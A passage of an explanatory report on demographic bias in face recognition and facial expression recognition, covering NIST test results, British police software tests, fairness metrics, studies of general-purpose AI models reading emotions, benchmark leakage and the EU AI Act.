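Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photos of 8.49 million people. Of the four photo collections, only the mugshots included each person's race. For the other three, NIST used country of birth instead, covering 24 countries.

False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false non-match rates usually differed by less than a factor of 3. In good-quality photos from immigration applications, false matches were most common among people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among people born in Eastern Europe. They were two to five times as common among women as among men, and more common among children and old people. Some algorithms developed in China had low false match rates on East Asian faces.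 According to NIST, Grother took the Asian developers' results as a sign that more diverse training data might help, although the study did not test what caused the differences.

The false non-match results support the explanation based on photography. In mugshots, Black people had the lowest rates. In border photos, people born in Africa and the Caribbean had higher rates than others. Police take mugshots with a set-up designed to produce good pictures of people of every race, whereas border photos often fall short of the standards. The comparison is imperfect because Black Americans and travellers born in Africa are different populations. Grother and colleagues also warn that the time between a person's two mugshots may differ by race, and ageing has a large effect on false non-matches.

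### Current figures

By 2022 the differences had shrunk, according to Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias*, though it was hard to measure by how much. They have not disappeared. In slides that NIST updated in December 2025, one algorithm falsely matches about 1 in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65, and about 1 in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35. NIST had set the algorithm's threshold for a nominal false match rate of 3 in 100,000, so an operator who relied on that figure would get about 460 times as many false matches as expected among the older Nigerian women.

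Gallery searches are harder to interpret because the result also depends on who is in the gallery. NIST sets the threshold so that 0.2% of searches for East European women who are not in the gallery return a false match. With one algorithm, the rate for East Asian women was about 200 times higher, or roughly 40%. But the gallery held 94,115 East Asian women and only 27,994 East European women, so a search for an East Asian woman had 3.4 times as many chances of a false match within her group. If we assume false matches occur only within a group, the algorithm itself accounts for a factor of about 60. NIST also gives a factor of 19 for West African women. Only 10,675 of them were in the gallery, so the same adjustment raises that figure to about 50.

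NIST's slides also show an algorithm whose false alarm rate for every group was at most three times its rate for East European women. Large differences are therefore avoidable, and a buyer needs results for the specific algorithm being sold.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of the Cognitec program that British police use to search the Police National Database. The laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, photographed 401 volunteers and searched for them among about 180,000 police photos, divided equally among Asian, Black and white men and women. With no threshold, the program ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. The table shows the results at two thresholds.

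| Group | Searches that wrongly return someone, threshold 0.8 | Searches that find the right person, threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 91% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 98% |
| Black | 5.5% | 87% |

Raising the threshold to 0.9 removed that difference by eliminating false positives, but the program then missed 13% of Black people and 2% of Asian people who were in the database. The 5.5% rate combines very different rates for Black men (0.4%) and Black women (9.9%). The white rate of 0.04% is very imprecise because it would mean only one or two errors even if all 3,914 searches for people outside the database had used photos of white people.

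If the only difference were that a group's scores were higher for both different-person and same-person pairs, the group would have more false matches and fewer misses. The results for Asian people fit this pattern. Black people had more of both errors, so something else was probably also involved, perhaps the uncontrolled lighting in many of the test photos.

The Home Office has since bought another algorithm, from IDEMIA. It can run at settings with no significant variation between groups, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The Cognitec program was an old version, and Cognitec told Biometric Update that later versions had significantly reduced the bias (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*).

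### Summarising many groups in one number

NIST's one-to-one tables cover 50 groups (five regions of birth, five age bands and two sexes), so NIST condenses their error rates into a few summary measures. If three groups have false match rates of 0.00001, 0.00003 and 0.00009, the geometric mean is the cube root of their product, 0.00003, and the ordinary mean is about 0.000043.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
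|---|---|---|
| Worst to best | 0.00009 / 0.00001 | 9 |
| Worst to ordinary mean | 0.00009 / 0.000043 | 2.1 |
| Worst to geometric mean | 0.00009 / 0.00003 | 3 |
| Average distance from the geometric mean, in powers of ten | (0.48 + 0 + 0.48) / 3 | 0.32 |
| Gini coefficient, standard form | half the average difference between groups / ordinary mean | 0.41 |

The Gini coefficient is best known as a measure of income inequality. It is 0 when all groups have the same rate.

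The worst-to-best ratio is the easiest to understand, but it depends entirely on two groups, and the best group's rate may be based on only a few errors. The ratio of the worst rate to the ordinary mean is limited because a very bad rate also raises the mean, so with three groups it can never exceed 3. If the worst rate in the example were ten times higher, at 0.0009, the ratio to the ordinary mean would rise only from 2.1 to 2.9, while the ratio to the geometric mean would rise from 3 to 14. If any group has no errors, the geometric mean is zero and the ratio to it is undefined.

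### Neutral faces labelled angry

In expression reading, a natural counterpart of the false match rate is the share of neutral faces that a system labels angry. Suppose a tester has photos of 1,000 people with neutral faces in each of three groups, and the system labels 10, 30 and 90 of them angry. The rates are 1%, 3% and 9%, so the worst rate is again 9 times the best and 3 times the geometric mean.

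The same ratio between groups means something different for expression systems than for recognition systems, because expression systems have much higher error rates. Suppose the anger scores of neutral faces follow a bell curve, and the system labels the top 5% angry. If a second group's scores are half a standard deviation higher, the system labels about 12.6% of its neutral faces angry. In the recognition example, a shift of half a standard deviation multiplied the error rate by seven. Here it multiplies the rate by only 2.5 but adds about 76 false labels per 1,000 people, compared with 0.2 additional false matches per 1,000 pairs in the recognition example. A vendor that published only the ratio would make the expression system look fairer than the recognition system. Testers should therefore publish the rates for every group beside any summary.

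Small samples are a bigger problem for expression tests than for recognition tests. Even with 1,000 people in each group, chance alone gives the ratio of 9 a 95% interval of about 5 to 17. With 100 people in each of the three groups, counts of 1, 3 and 5 errors would be unsurprising even if the true error rate were 3% in every group, and the worst-to-best ratio would then be 5.

Small samples can also hide a real difference. The National Physical Laboratory accepts a system as equitable if its performance doesn't vary between groups, if the variation isn't statistically significant, or if it makes no practical difference to the people concerned. Under the significance criterion, a tester who recruits fewer people is more likely to find a system fair. If a system wrongly labels 3 of 100 neutral faces in one group and 9 of 100 in another, the difference is not significant at the usual 5% level,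 but at 30 and 90 out of 1,000 it clearly is. The laboratory recruited 401 people partly because differences are harder to detect with fewer people. Testers of expression recognition should state in advance how large a difference their test could detect.

FACS coders would also have to check a sample from each group to confirm that the neutral faces are neutral. The test should count the opposite error too, the share of visibly angry faces that the system calls neutral. Otherwise a developer could nearly eliminate false anger labels for a group by making the system almost never call its members angry.

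### What studies of expression software found

In *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions*, Rhue (2018) tested two commercial services, Megvii's Face++ and one from Microsoft, on official portraits of professional basketball players. Privacy International's *Emotion-reading facial recognition displays racial bias* gives the number of players as 400. Official portraits are good photographs, so poor lighting is unlikely to explain her findings.

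On average, Face++ scored Black players as twice as angry as white players, according to The Conversation's *Emotion-reading tech fails the racial bias test*. Microsoft's service scored them as three times as contemptuous. Rhue then matched players by how much they smiled, and both services were still more likely to assign negative emotions to the Black players. In her example, Collison, who is Black, and Hayward, who is white, are both smiling. Face++ detected both smiles but scored Collison as nearly as angry as he was happy, and far angrier than Hayward. Microsoft's service scored Hayward as 98% happy, and Collison as 93% happy and a little contemptuous.

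In Microsoft's results, the difference appeared when a player's expression was ambiguous and disappeared as the smile widened. This pattern resembles displaced scores, since a constant shift towards contempt could decide the label of a face at rest but would hardly matter on a face with a broad smile. It also fits the finding that software can detect smiles fairly well without a neutral reference but needs one for the brows. Most people barely move their faces most of the time, and if a system misreads the resting faces of one group, its errors should be concentrated in those moments.

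The study matched the players' smiles but not their brows, which some players may have lowered slightly. A ratio of average scores is also not a ratio of wrong labels, since average contempt could triple from 0.2% to 0.6% without contempt ever being the top label. The sample was small, all male and drawn from one profession, and *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias* (2025) points out that Rhue used only two race labels.

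The 2025 audit used FairFace, a large set of photos with labels for several races, to test two models, one trained on AffectNet and one on RAF-DB. FairFace has far more faces than the basketball portraits but no expression labels. Testing on it can show that a model classifies faces from one group as angry more often, but somebody has to look at the photos before calling those outputs errors.

Most expression datasets have no labels for sex, age or ethnicity, so Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Bias and Fairness in Facial Expression Recognition*, used RAF-DB, which has all three, and CelebA, a collection of celebrity photos labeled for sex, youth and smiling. They compared three methods for accuracy and fairness. *Balancing the Scales* (2024) describes a newer method and compares it with the earlier work at detecting smiles in 39,920 CelebA photos. On a fairness score where higher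 is better, the earlier work got 98.3 for sex, 98.1 for age and 96.9 for both combined, and the newer method got 99.1, 98.9 and 98.0.

The differences between groups in detecting smiles are therefore small, and neither method had much room to improve. But smiles are the easiest expression to detect, and CelebA labels faces only as smiling or not smiling, in equal numbers. The scores are little help in judging whether a system wrongly reads anger into an older woman's resting face. Fairness was lowest for the combined groups in both cases, as in the British police test, where the average for Black people hid the difference between men and women.

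*Faces of Fairness* (2025) examines who appears in expression training datasets, including AffectNet, ExpW, FER-2013 and RAF-DB. White people make up more than half of the images, and men outnumber women by about 50%. Children up to 15 and people over 54 account for less than 5%. Neutral and happy faces are the most common, and fearful and disgusted ones the rarest. Images that combine a rare age group with a rare expression are rarer still. RAF-DB has 12,271 training images. If 5% of them showed children or older people, and 3% of those showed fear, a network would have about 18 examples of fear on those faces to learn from.

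NIST's groups are defined by sex, age and region of birth, but tests of expression reading need at least one more group, people whose faces move differently because of a stroke, nerve damage, scarring or a condition present from birth. If the left side of a man's face is paralysed, only the right corner of his lips rises when he smiles, and a one-sided lip movement is the textbook sign of contempt. A system could measure the movement perfectly and still label his smile as contempt every time. Face recognition could probably still match him, because his face looks much the same in both photos. A fair test of expression software would include such people and report their results separately, because they are too few to change the overall average much.

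### When the labels are biased

The Federation of American Scientists defines bias in face recognition as making more errors on some groups than on others, and notes that there is an objectively correct answer to whether two images show the same person. But emotion labels are assigned by raters, so a difference in accuracy between groups may come from the system or from the people who labelled the photos.

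Suppose a test set has photos of 100 Black men and 100 white men, all with relaxed faces. Raters wrongly label 15 of the Black men and 5 of the white men as angry. The table shows how two systems would score.

| System | Accuracy against raters, Black men | Accuracy against raters, white men | Relaxed faces called angry, Black men | Relaxed faces called angry, white men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the raters exactly | 100% | 100% | 15% | 5% |
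| Labels every face neutral, correctly | 85% | 95% | 0% | 0% |

Because the accuracy table is scored against the raters' labels, it makes the system that copies the raters' mistakes look perfectly fair and the system that makes no mistakes look biased against Black men.

A tester can separate the system's errors from the raters' errors in two ways. FACS coders can code each photo, preferably beside a neutral one of the same person, or an animator can apply identical movements to digital faces that differ in skin colour, age or bone structure. If the system's anger score changes when only the face at rest changes, the system is at fault, regardless of how raters judge the faces. Digital faces may not look or move quite like real ones, so this second test is better for finding problems than for ruling them out.

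Neither method shows whether the person felt angry. If people in two groups differ in how often they show a feeling on their faces, a system that measures facial movement equally well for both will still infer feelings less accurately for one. Self-reports might reveal this, but only if a test collected them from enough people in each group.

### Lighting, head angle and covered faces

A poor photo mostly causes misses in face recognition, but in expression reading it can cause either a miss or a false alarm, depending on how it changes the face's appearance.

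Underexposure mostly hides facial movement. A digital photo usually stores brightness on a scale from 0 to 255. Suppose a frown creates a crease between the brows that reflects 10% less light than the surrounding skin. If the camera records the skin at 180, it records the crease at 162, a difference of 18. If the skin is dark or badly lit and the camera records it at 30, the crease is at 27, and random variation between pixels, called noise, could easily hide the difference of 3. Brightening the picture later doesn't help, because it magnifies the noise as well. Too much light can erase the crease on fair skin by bringing both skin and crease to the maximum of 255. A lamp directly overhead can cast a shadow below the brow that looks like a frown.

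Head angle can produce a false expression without any fault in the picture. Suppose a woman's brows are 20 mm above her eyes and 8 mm further forward. If the camera looks down at her from an angle φ, the vertical distance it sees between brows and eyes is

20 cos φ − 8 sin φ

From 15 degrees above, the distance to her brows appears to be 17.2 mm. If a full frown would bring it down to 16 mm, software that ignored the angle would score her relaxed face as 70% of a frown. From 15 degrees below, the distance would appear to be 21.4 mm, and her brows would seem slightly raised. A kiosk camera 60 cm away would view her from 15 degrees above if it were 16 cm higher than her eyes and she did not tilt her head towards it. If the installer set the camera at the eye height of an average man, the software would misread more women than men as frowning, even if it had been trained on perfectly balanced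 data.

A 3D tracker estimates the head's angle and can correct for it. The correction depends on how far the person's brows protrude, which the tracker also has to estimate, so it reduces the error but may not eliminate it. A recording of the person's neutral expression, taken with the same camera at the same angle, would remove most of the error.

Masks, hands, beards and sunglasses cover part of the face. A face-recognition system can still compare the visible parts, but a mask hides the mouth and chin movements AU12, AU17 and AU24, so an expression reader has to guess from the eyes and cheeks or give no answer. Sunglasses hide the eyelids and often the brows. Beards and religious head coverings are more common in some groups than others, so the effect of covering will also differ between groups.

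Good recognition results under varied conditions don't carry over to expression reading. The National Physical Laboratory took formal portraits, phone pictures, ordinary camera pictures and selfies of the same volunteers, and many of the pictures were taken outdoors. Except in the formal portraits, it didn't control lighting or expression, and it allowed sunglasses. The software's ranking of the right person was still near-perfect, so recognition software can ignore such changes, including the changes of expression that an expression reader has to detect.

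The design of that test would still be worth copying. A tester could film each volunteer with several cameras at once, so that the expression is identical and only the angle differs, and then repeat the session under different lamps. Any difference between the simultaneous readings must be an error, even if nobody knows what the person felt. Testers can also alter existing pictures by computer, as Inoshita and Ueno did. That is easier, but uniformly darkening a photo doesn't quite reproduce a dim car, where light comes from one side and changes as the car moves. In either case, the tester should report the results for each demographic group separately, because an average could hide the fact that a system fails in poor light mainly for people with dark skin.

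### Which remedies carry over

Of the improvements to face recognition, better photography applies most directly to reading expressions. Grother and colleagues suggest research on cameras that detect the face and adjust to it. Such a camera could set the exposure for the skin instead of the background, and a kiosk could move its camera to the person's eye level. Both changes would help expression readers for the same reason they help recognition systems. A car has less room to move a camera, and the driver can't stop to pose.

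Quality checks from face recognition can also be used for expression reading, but rejecting an image has different consequences. A passport applicant whose photo is rejected can take another one, while an expression reader that rejects a frame for poor light usually has to give no answer. The operator should count these refusals by group, since otherwise the system could replace a high error rate for dark-skinned drivers with a high refusal rate and appear fair. The checks must also not depend on expression, because a neutral-face check, such as the one in OFIQ, would reject the faces the system is supposed to read.

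More balanced training data should reduce displaced scores in both face recognition and expression reading, but it is harder to obtain for expressions because somebody has to label each face. If raters see anger in relaxed Black faces, adding more photos of Black people with similar labels would reinforce the error. The new photos would need codes for facial movements, or labels from raters whom the developer had checked for this bias.

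Raising the threshold in face recognition reduces false matches but increases missed ones, as the British results show. Most emotion classifiers have no threshold, so developers would first have to add one. NIST advises operators to set the threshold based on the group with the highest false positive rate. With an emotion classifier, fewer people in every group would then be wrongly labelled angry, but more expressions would be missed.

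After a false non-match at a gate, the traveller knows that the gate hasn't opened and can try again, which often solves the problem. A second attempt helps little with expression reading. A job applicant whom the software has scored as hostile probably doesn't know it, and if the shape of her brow caused the score, another attempt would give the same result.

In the 2019 test, some search algorithms had about the same false positive rate for every group. Grother and colleagues point out that a search system can use its gallery to reduce differences between groups, which a system that compares only two photos can't do. For example, it can lower a face's scores if the face resembles many people in the gallery. An expression reader has no gallery. Comparing each face with the average resting face of the person's group would be a poor substitute, because the software would have to guess the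 group and would still misread anyone who differed from the average. The closest equivalent is the person's own neutral reference, which a system meant for strangers usually lacks.

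## General-purpose AI models as expression readers

Users can also show a face to a general-purpose AI model, such as those behind chatbots, and ask what the face expresses. Developers did not build these models to read expressions, but the models can choose from the same list of labels as a dedicated classifier and explain their choice. A company that already pays for such a model can try this with just a few lines of instructions.

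### From a photograph to a written answer

*Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design of these models as having three parts. A vision encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers. A connector converts the lists into tokens, the units in which a language model also receives words. The language model processes these tokens together with the question, calculates a probability for every possible next token, and writes its answer one token at a time.

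This process doesn't measure the person's resting face. A user could add a neutral photo to the question, but Zhang and colleagues, like most testers, sent one photo at a time. The written answer has no score that an operator could compare with a threshold. Developers don't publish lists of the people in their training photos, so a tester can't make a subject-exclusive split.

### Accuracy on photographs

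Zhang and colleagues gave 20 models the same instructions and 11,072 photos from the test sets of four public datasets. The table compares some of their results with those of POSTER++, the dedicated classifier that Jamróz and colleagues retrained. The two studies may not have used exactly the same photos and labels.

| System | Expression photos it trained on | Right on RAF-DB | Right on AffectNet |
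|---|---|---|---|
| POSTER++ | same dataset | 92% | 67% |
| POSTER++ | the other dataset | 75% | 49% |
| InternVL3-38B | unknown | 79% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | unknown | 73% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | unknown | 67% | 51% |
| GPT-5 | unknown | 23% | 13% |

The best general models of 2025 therefore did about as well as a dedicated classifier tested on a dataset it had not trained on. This is the fairer comparison for a system that must read strangers' faces. The general models did much worse than a classifier trained and tested on the same dataset. On AffectNet, they also matched the label less often than a second human rater, who matched it 61% of the time.

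GPT-5's result is probably a poor measure of its visual ability. Its F1 for happy faces, the easiest expression to recognize, was 0.16, while most of the models scored above 0.7. Zhang and colleagues found that the OpenAI models tended to answer "neutral" when a picture was blurry.

An OpenAI model came first in a different test, reported in *Reading Smiles* (Tsangko, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues, 2025). Ten general models and one dedicated classifier labelled 3,500 AffectNet photos, 500 for each of seven emotions. The OpenAI model was right on 53%, and the classifier on 44%. The researchers call the model GPT-4o, but their results table lists it as GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, so it isn't clear which one they tested. In Zhang and colleagues' test, GPT-4o was right on 13% of AffectNet photos.

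The instructions may explain part of the gap. Tsangko and colleagues told the OpenAI model that it was helping a humanitarian study and must always answer and never refuse. The other models received only the request to choose an emotion, so the ranking isn't quite like for like. A model that answers "neutral" may have detected no expression, or its training may have made it avoid guessing at people's feelings. Tsangko and colleagues point out that a closed model's owner can change it at any time, including the guardrails that limit its answers. A tester should therefore allow "no answer" as a reply and count it separately, so that caution isn't mistaken for an inability to read expressions.

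### How the question changes the score

Hallmen, Deuser and colleagues (2026), in *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models*, measured the effect of the question directly. They used a benchmark of 2,500 computer-generated portraits, each rated by four psychology experts on 40 emotions from 0 (absent) to 7. They measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. On the five emotions that the experts agreed on most, the agreement between two experts was 0.468.

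Gemini 2.5 Flash scored −0.001 with one of the benchmark's prompts and 0.432 with another. The first prompt required exactly 25 emotions for every face, so a model that detects three emotions in a portrait has to list 22 more. The experts rated most of those extra emotions as absent. The second prompt had no quota, but it also included worked examples and used a different answer format, so the quota may not explain the whole difference.

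Hallmen and colleagues then changed how they read the answers of eleven open-weight models, whose inner numbers anyone can inspect. They asked one question per emotion, such as "Does this face express anger?", and calculated

score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

from the probabilities that the model gave to the two answers. One model's written list for a portrait left out elation, which three of the four experts had marked as present. Its score for elation was only 0.011, but that was higher than its score for elation on 84% of the portraits. The written list had thrown this information away.

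Asking about one emotion at a time and using the probability raised the models' average agreement with an expert from 0.425 to 0.553, about the same as a classifier that the benchmark's makers had trained for the task (0.555). Each change accounted for about half the gain. All eleven models agreed with an expert more closely than a second expert did, but only one clearly beat the average of three experts.

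Hallmen and colleagues got this result after mapping each model's scores onto the 0 to 7 scale so that high and low ratings were as common as in the experts' answers. This step requires some photos that experts have already rated, and without it the average gain shrank to 0.021. On 2,052 real photographs of people posing six expressions, the new method raised accuracy by only 3 points, and it lowered accuracy by about 2 points when the researchers left out the neutral faces.

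For a vendor test, the probability is useful even where it doesn't improve accuracy, because it gives the tester a score for every face. The tester can then set each model's threshold at a fixed false-alarm rate, as NIST does in face recognition. A company that sells access to a model only over the internet would have to supply these probabilities. Asking the model repeatedly is a poor substitute, since the average of 16 written answers scored no better than the ordinary written answers.

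### Visible teeth and raised eyebrows

Tsangko and colleagues also wanted to know which parts of a face the models rely on. One person marked whether the teeth were visible in each of the 3,500 photos. They were visible in 378 of the 500 happy faces and 112 of the neutral ones. To compare photos with and without visible teeth, the researchers averaged the share of correct answers over the seven emotions, so that the larger number of happy faces with visible teeth could not by itself raise the score.

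The OpenAI model averaged 0.56 for faces with visible teeth and 0.45 for the others. Nearly all the general models also scored lower without visible teeth, as did the dedicated classifier, which fell from 0.46 to 0.39. Tsangko and colleagues suspect that the models take a shortcut, linking teeth to smiles and smiles to happiness. But a smile that shows the teeth is usually bigger, and a scream is easier to recognise than a tense, closed mouth, so people might well show the same drop. A tester could check whether the models rely on the teeth themselves by editing them in or out of a photo and changing nothing else.

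The OpenAI model also described each face and scored its valence and arousal. Tsangko and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts both scores from the model's descriptions of the eyebrows, lips, eyes, forehead and teeth. The descriptions accounted for 72% of the variation in valence and 77% of the variation in arousal. Raised eyebrows had the largest effect, adding 0.64 to valence on a scale from −1 to 1. Slightly open lips added 0.30, while a wrinkled forehead subtracted 0.39. Visible teeth added only 0.08 to valence but 0.16 to arousal.

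If the model used such a rule, it would make predictable mistakes, because frightened people raise their eyebrows too. But the formula doesn't prove that it did. The features are the model's own reports, and its report on the teeth matched the human annotator's in only 69% of photos. The researchers' answer format put the emotion before the features, so the model may have chosen "happiness" and then filled in features to match. It may also have learned some of the pattern from the prompt's only worked example, a happy face with visible teeth, raised eyebrows and a valence of 0.85.

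The clearest sign that the model used a shortcut comes from photos in which it reported teeth that weren't visible. It called most of these faces happy, including every one labelled as surprised. Its accuracy on them was still 61%, presumably because many were happy, but the average over the seven emotions was only 0.33.

### Race, sex and skin tone

Dedicated systems have scored Black faces as angrier than white ones, and general models could do the same if their training text associates Black people with anger. Kamruzzaman, Cercas Curry and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing Race, Feeling Bias*, tested four open models for such associations. They used 400 portraits with neutral expressions, 100 each of Asian, Black, Latin and white people, and 2,100 short descriptions of emotional events, such as a friend spreading rumours. They asked the models what main emotion the person pictured would feel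 during the event.

When the question gave the person's race and sex in words, without a picture, the models answered "anger" about 34,300 times for Black people and 24,600 times for Asian people, or 40% more often. They answered "shame" most often for Asian people. They assigned more anger and frustration to men, and more sadness and fear to women. When only a photograph showed the person's race, the differences between races were smaller, although the models still assigned the most anger to Black people. The models could tell race from the photos 77% of the time, so Kamruzzaman and colleagues conclude that they mostly recognised it but used it less. Among the Black faces, the models assigned the most anger to the darkest group.

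The skin-tone result comes from only 16 photos for each combination of tone and sex, and the people in them differed in more than skin tone. The researchers report that most differences are statistically significant, which is easy to reach with about 30 million answers. Many of those answers came from repeating the same question, so they are not all independent evidence.

When Kamruzzaman and colleagues asked models for explanations, some declined to give them for certain groups, most noticeably Black women. A vendor test would need to count refusals by group for both general and dedicated models.

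General models also judge character from the shape of a face. *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* reports that when GPT-4o picked the more competent of two faces, its choice matched the one human prejudice would predict in 88% of 600 trials, where guessing would give 50%. For trustworthiness, the figure was 73%. With the most similar pairs of faces, the figures fell to 70% for competence and 53% for trustworthiness. A resting face can therefore affect the model's opinion of a person.

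Neither study tested models on reading expressions, so neither gives an error rate. Researchers could measure one with Kamruzzaman and colleagues' 400 portraits by calculating the share of neutral faces in each group that a model labels angry.

### Moving faces

A video contains too many frames for a general model to process them all in detail, so developers usually sample a few. If the model receives one frame a second, an expression that lasts 0.4 seconds has a 40% chance of appearing in a sampled frame.

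In *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?*, Agarwal, Tsaftaris and colleagues (2026) compared general models with two dedicated video classifiers. They used 700 clips from DFEW, evenly divided among seven emotions, and 495 from MAFW, evenly divided among eleven. They also shuffled the frames to test whether their order mattered.

| System | Type | DFEW, frames in order | DFEW, shuffled | MAFW, frames in order | MAFW, shuffled |
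|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE-DFER | dedicated | 61% | 52% | 39% | 34% |
| HiCMAE | dedicated | 62% | 53% | 44% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | general | 63% | 61% | 39% | 38% |
| Qwen3-VL | general | 58% | 59% | 33% | 33% |

The researchers conclude that general models struggle to beat dedicated classifiers. That is true of most of the models they tested, but Gemini 2.5 Flash was about level with the classifiers, even though the classifiers had trained on other clips from the same two collections. Shuffling the video frames lowered the classifiers' scores by 5 to 9 points and those of the general models, including Gemini, by almost nothing, so the general models were making little use of the order of the frames.

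Sampling more frames didn't fix this. Qwen2.5-VL improved when Agarwal and colleagues raised the rate from one frame a second to about five, but at higher rates it got worse and eventually did worse than it had at one. They had more success when the model first described in words what happened between the sampled frames, then used those descriptions along with the frames. On DFEW, this raised its F1 from 0.46 to 0.48, still well below the dedicated classifiers' 0.56 and 0.57.

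All these systems also did poorly on rarer emotions. On MAFW, Gemini 2.5 Flash had an F1 of 0.60 for happiness and 0.09 for helplessness. Agarwal and colleagues found that the model did better on emotions whose names occur more often in books. A shortage of examples may be only part of the cause, because the dedicated classifiers had a similar pattern and helplessness has no well-known facial expression.

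### Words, voice and surroundings

The best argument for general models is that they can use more than the face. A person who hears "I'm fine" in a flat voice after an argument can tell how the speaker feels without studying their face. General models handle words well. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave six models five standard tests of how well people understand emotions. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for the people in the original studies.

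If the words carry most of the information, though, the model may gain little from seeing the face. Kim, Kim and colleagues tested this in *When Audio and Video Mislead* (2026), using two collections of recorded conversations, MELD and IEMOCAP. Three open models received transcripts of an utterance and up to ten earlier ones, with or without the recording. The table shows how often they chose the right emotion.

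| Model | Dataset | Words only | Words and voice | Words and video | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | MELD | 61.9% | 63.2% | 61.0% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | IEMOCAP | 49.8% | 51.4% | 48.2% | 50.4% |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | MELD | 36.6% | 40.7% | 36.9% | 36.6% |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | IEMOCAP | 46.3% | 50.5% | 45.5% | 49.2% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | MELD | 43.1% | 43.4% | 41.9% | 44.5% |
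| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | IEMOCAP | 45.1% | 48.6% | 46.0% | 47.8% |

These models benefited from context, but generally not from seeing the face. Adding the voice raised accuracy by 2.5 points on average, while adding the video, which includes the face, lowered it by about half a point. In five of the six rows, the models did better with words and voice than with words, voice and video together.

Kim and colleagues then kept the words but replaced the sound and picture with those of an unrelated conversation. Accuracy was lower than with the matching recording in every case. For Qwen2.5-Omni on MELD it fell to 58.2%, lower than with no recording. A car system could have the same problem when it films the driver while the radio or a passenger is talking.

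Those three models are older and weaker than the best available now. *Face Is Not All You Need* (Jia, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested the newest models of any comparable study, using 2,000 short videos and seven emotions. Some clips were complete, and others lacked the sound, the picture, or some or all of the detail in the face. On complete clips, ByteDance's Doubao Seed 2.0 was right on 51%, Qwen3.5-Plus on 48%, Gemini 3.1 Flash on 46% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 nano on 23%. With sound alone, all four scored between 41% and 44%. GPT-5.4 nano was nearly twice as accurate without the picture as with it, which again suggests that something other than poor vision holds OpenAI's models back on faces. However, GPT-5.4 nano is the smallest model in its family, and none of the four is its developer's strongest.

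Jia and colleagues conclude that sound, body language and surroundings make up for a damaged view of the face. Their comparison is shaky because each condition seems to use different clips. Gemini 3.1 Flash scored 51% on clips missing facial detail, 5 points higher than on complete clips. Losing the detail is unlikely to have helped, so some sets of clips were probably easier than others. Kim and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same utterances in every condition.

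Jia and colleagues also scored each model's written reasoning. Qwen3.5-Plus got 6.7 out of 10 for describing what was in the clip and 5.3 for inferring the emotion from it. The gap fits the distinction between measuring a movement and knowing what it means. But Qwen3.5-Plus was also the judge, and the two scales may not be comparable.

Body movement may help more. Piterman, Dery and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI emotion recognition from bodily gestures and vocal tone*, found that Gemini 2 Pro recognised 71% of emotions from gestures and 47% from tone of voice, compared with 77% and 45% for people. The model was better at positive gestures (85%) than negative ones (59%), while people did equally well on both. The test had only 34 gesture clips, but if the pattern holds, a system meant to notice distress would miss it more often than a person.

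### Photographs that the model may have seen

Almost all these scores come from public test material. *Toward Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) lists many new benchmarks, several of which reuse old collections such as AffectNet, RAF-DB and MELD. Jia and colleagues took most of their clips from four public datasets. Zhang and colleagues guarded against leakage by using only the official test photos. This works for a classifier trained only on the official training photos, but not for a model trained on data collected from the web, where the test photos also appear.

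A model can have an advantage on a dataset without having trained on it. AffectNet's pictures were found by searching the web for emotion words. A stock photo that came up for "angry man" may still be on a page with that caption, and general models train on vast numbers of pictures with the text beside them. The model could then have learned the answer for that photo.

Suppose a model would be right on 50% of new photos, but has already seen a fifth of the test photos with a caption and gets 90% of those right. Its score is

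0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90% = 58%

and the extra 8 points would look like better expression reading. Nobody outside the company knows the real share. Tsangko and colleagues accept that their results could include this effect. The modest scores on AffectNet suggest that the models of 2025 hadn't memorised most of its labels, but that says nothing about later ones. Published psychology tests have the same weakness. Piterman and colleagues cite studies in which GPT-4o beat people at naming feelings from photos of eyes, in a test that has been public for many years.

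Testing models on unpublished images would remove most of the doubt about whether they had seen the test images before. A tester could film new volunteers, never publish the images, and also run every model on a public dataset of similar difficulty for people. If a model scored 60% on the public photos and 50% on the new ones while people scored the same on both, the model's earlier exposure to the public photos would probably explain the gap.

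Keeping the test images secret is harder than in face recognition, because a large closed model normally runs on its developer's computers, so the company being tested would receive every photo. The tester would need either a copy of the model on neutral machines or the company's agreement to delete the photos, and would probably have to film new people for each round. The company would also have to keep the tested version unchanged and available, or the score would apply to a model that customers no longer use.

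## What the law requires and who tests

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, bans emotion recognition at work and in education, classes it as high-risk in most other places, and requires organisations to tell people when they use it.

### Where the law draws the line

Under the AI Act, an emotion recognition system is one "for the purpose of identifying or inferring emotions or intentions" from biometric data, which include facial images. The quotation is from *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's copy of the text as amended in July 2026.

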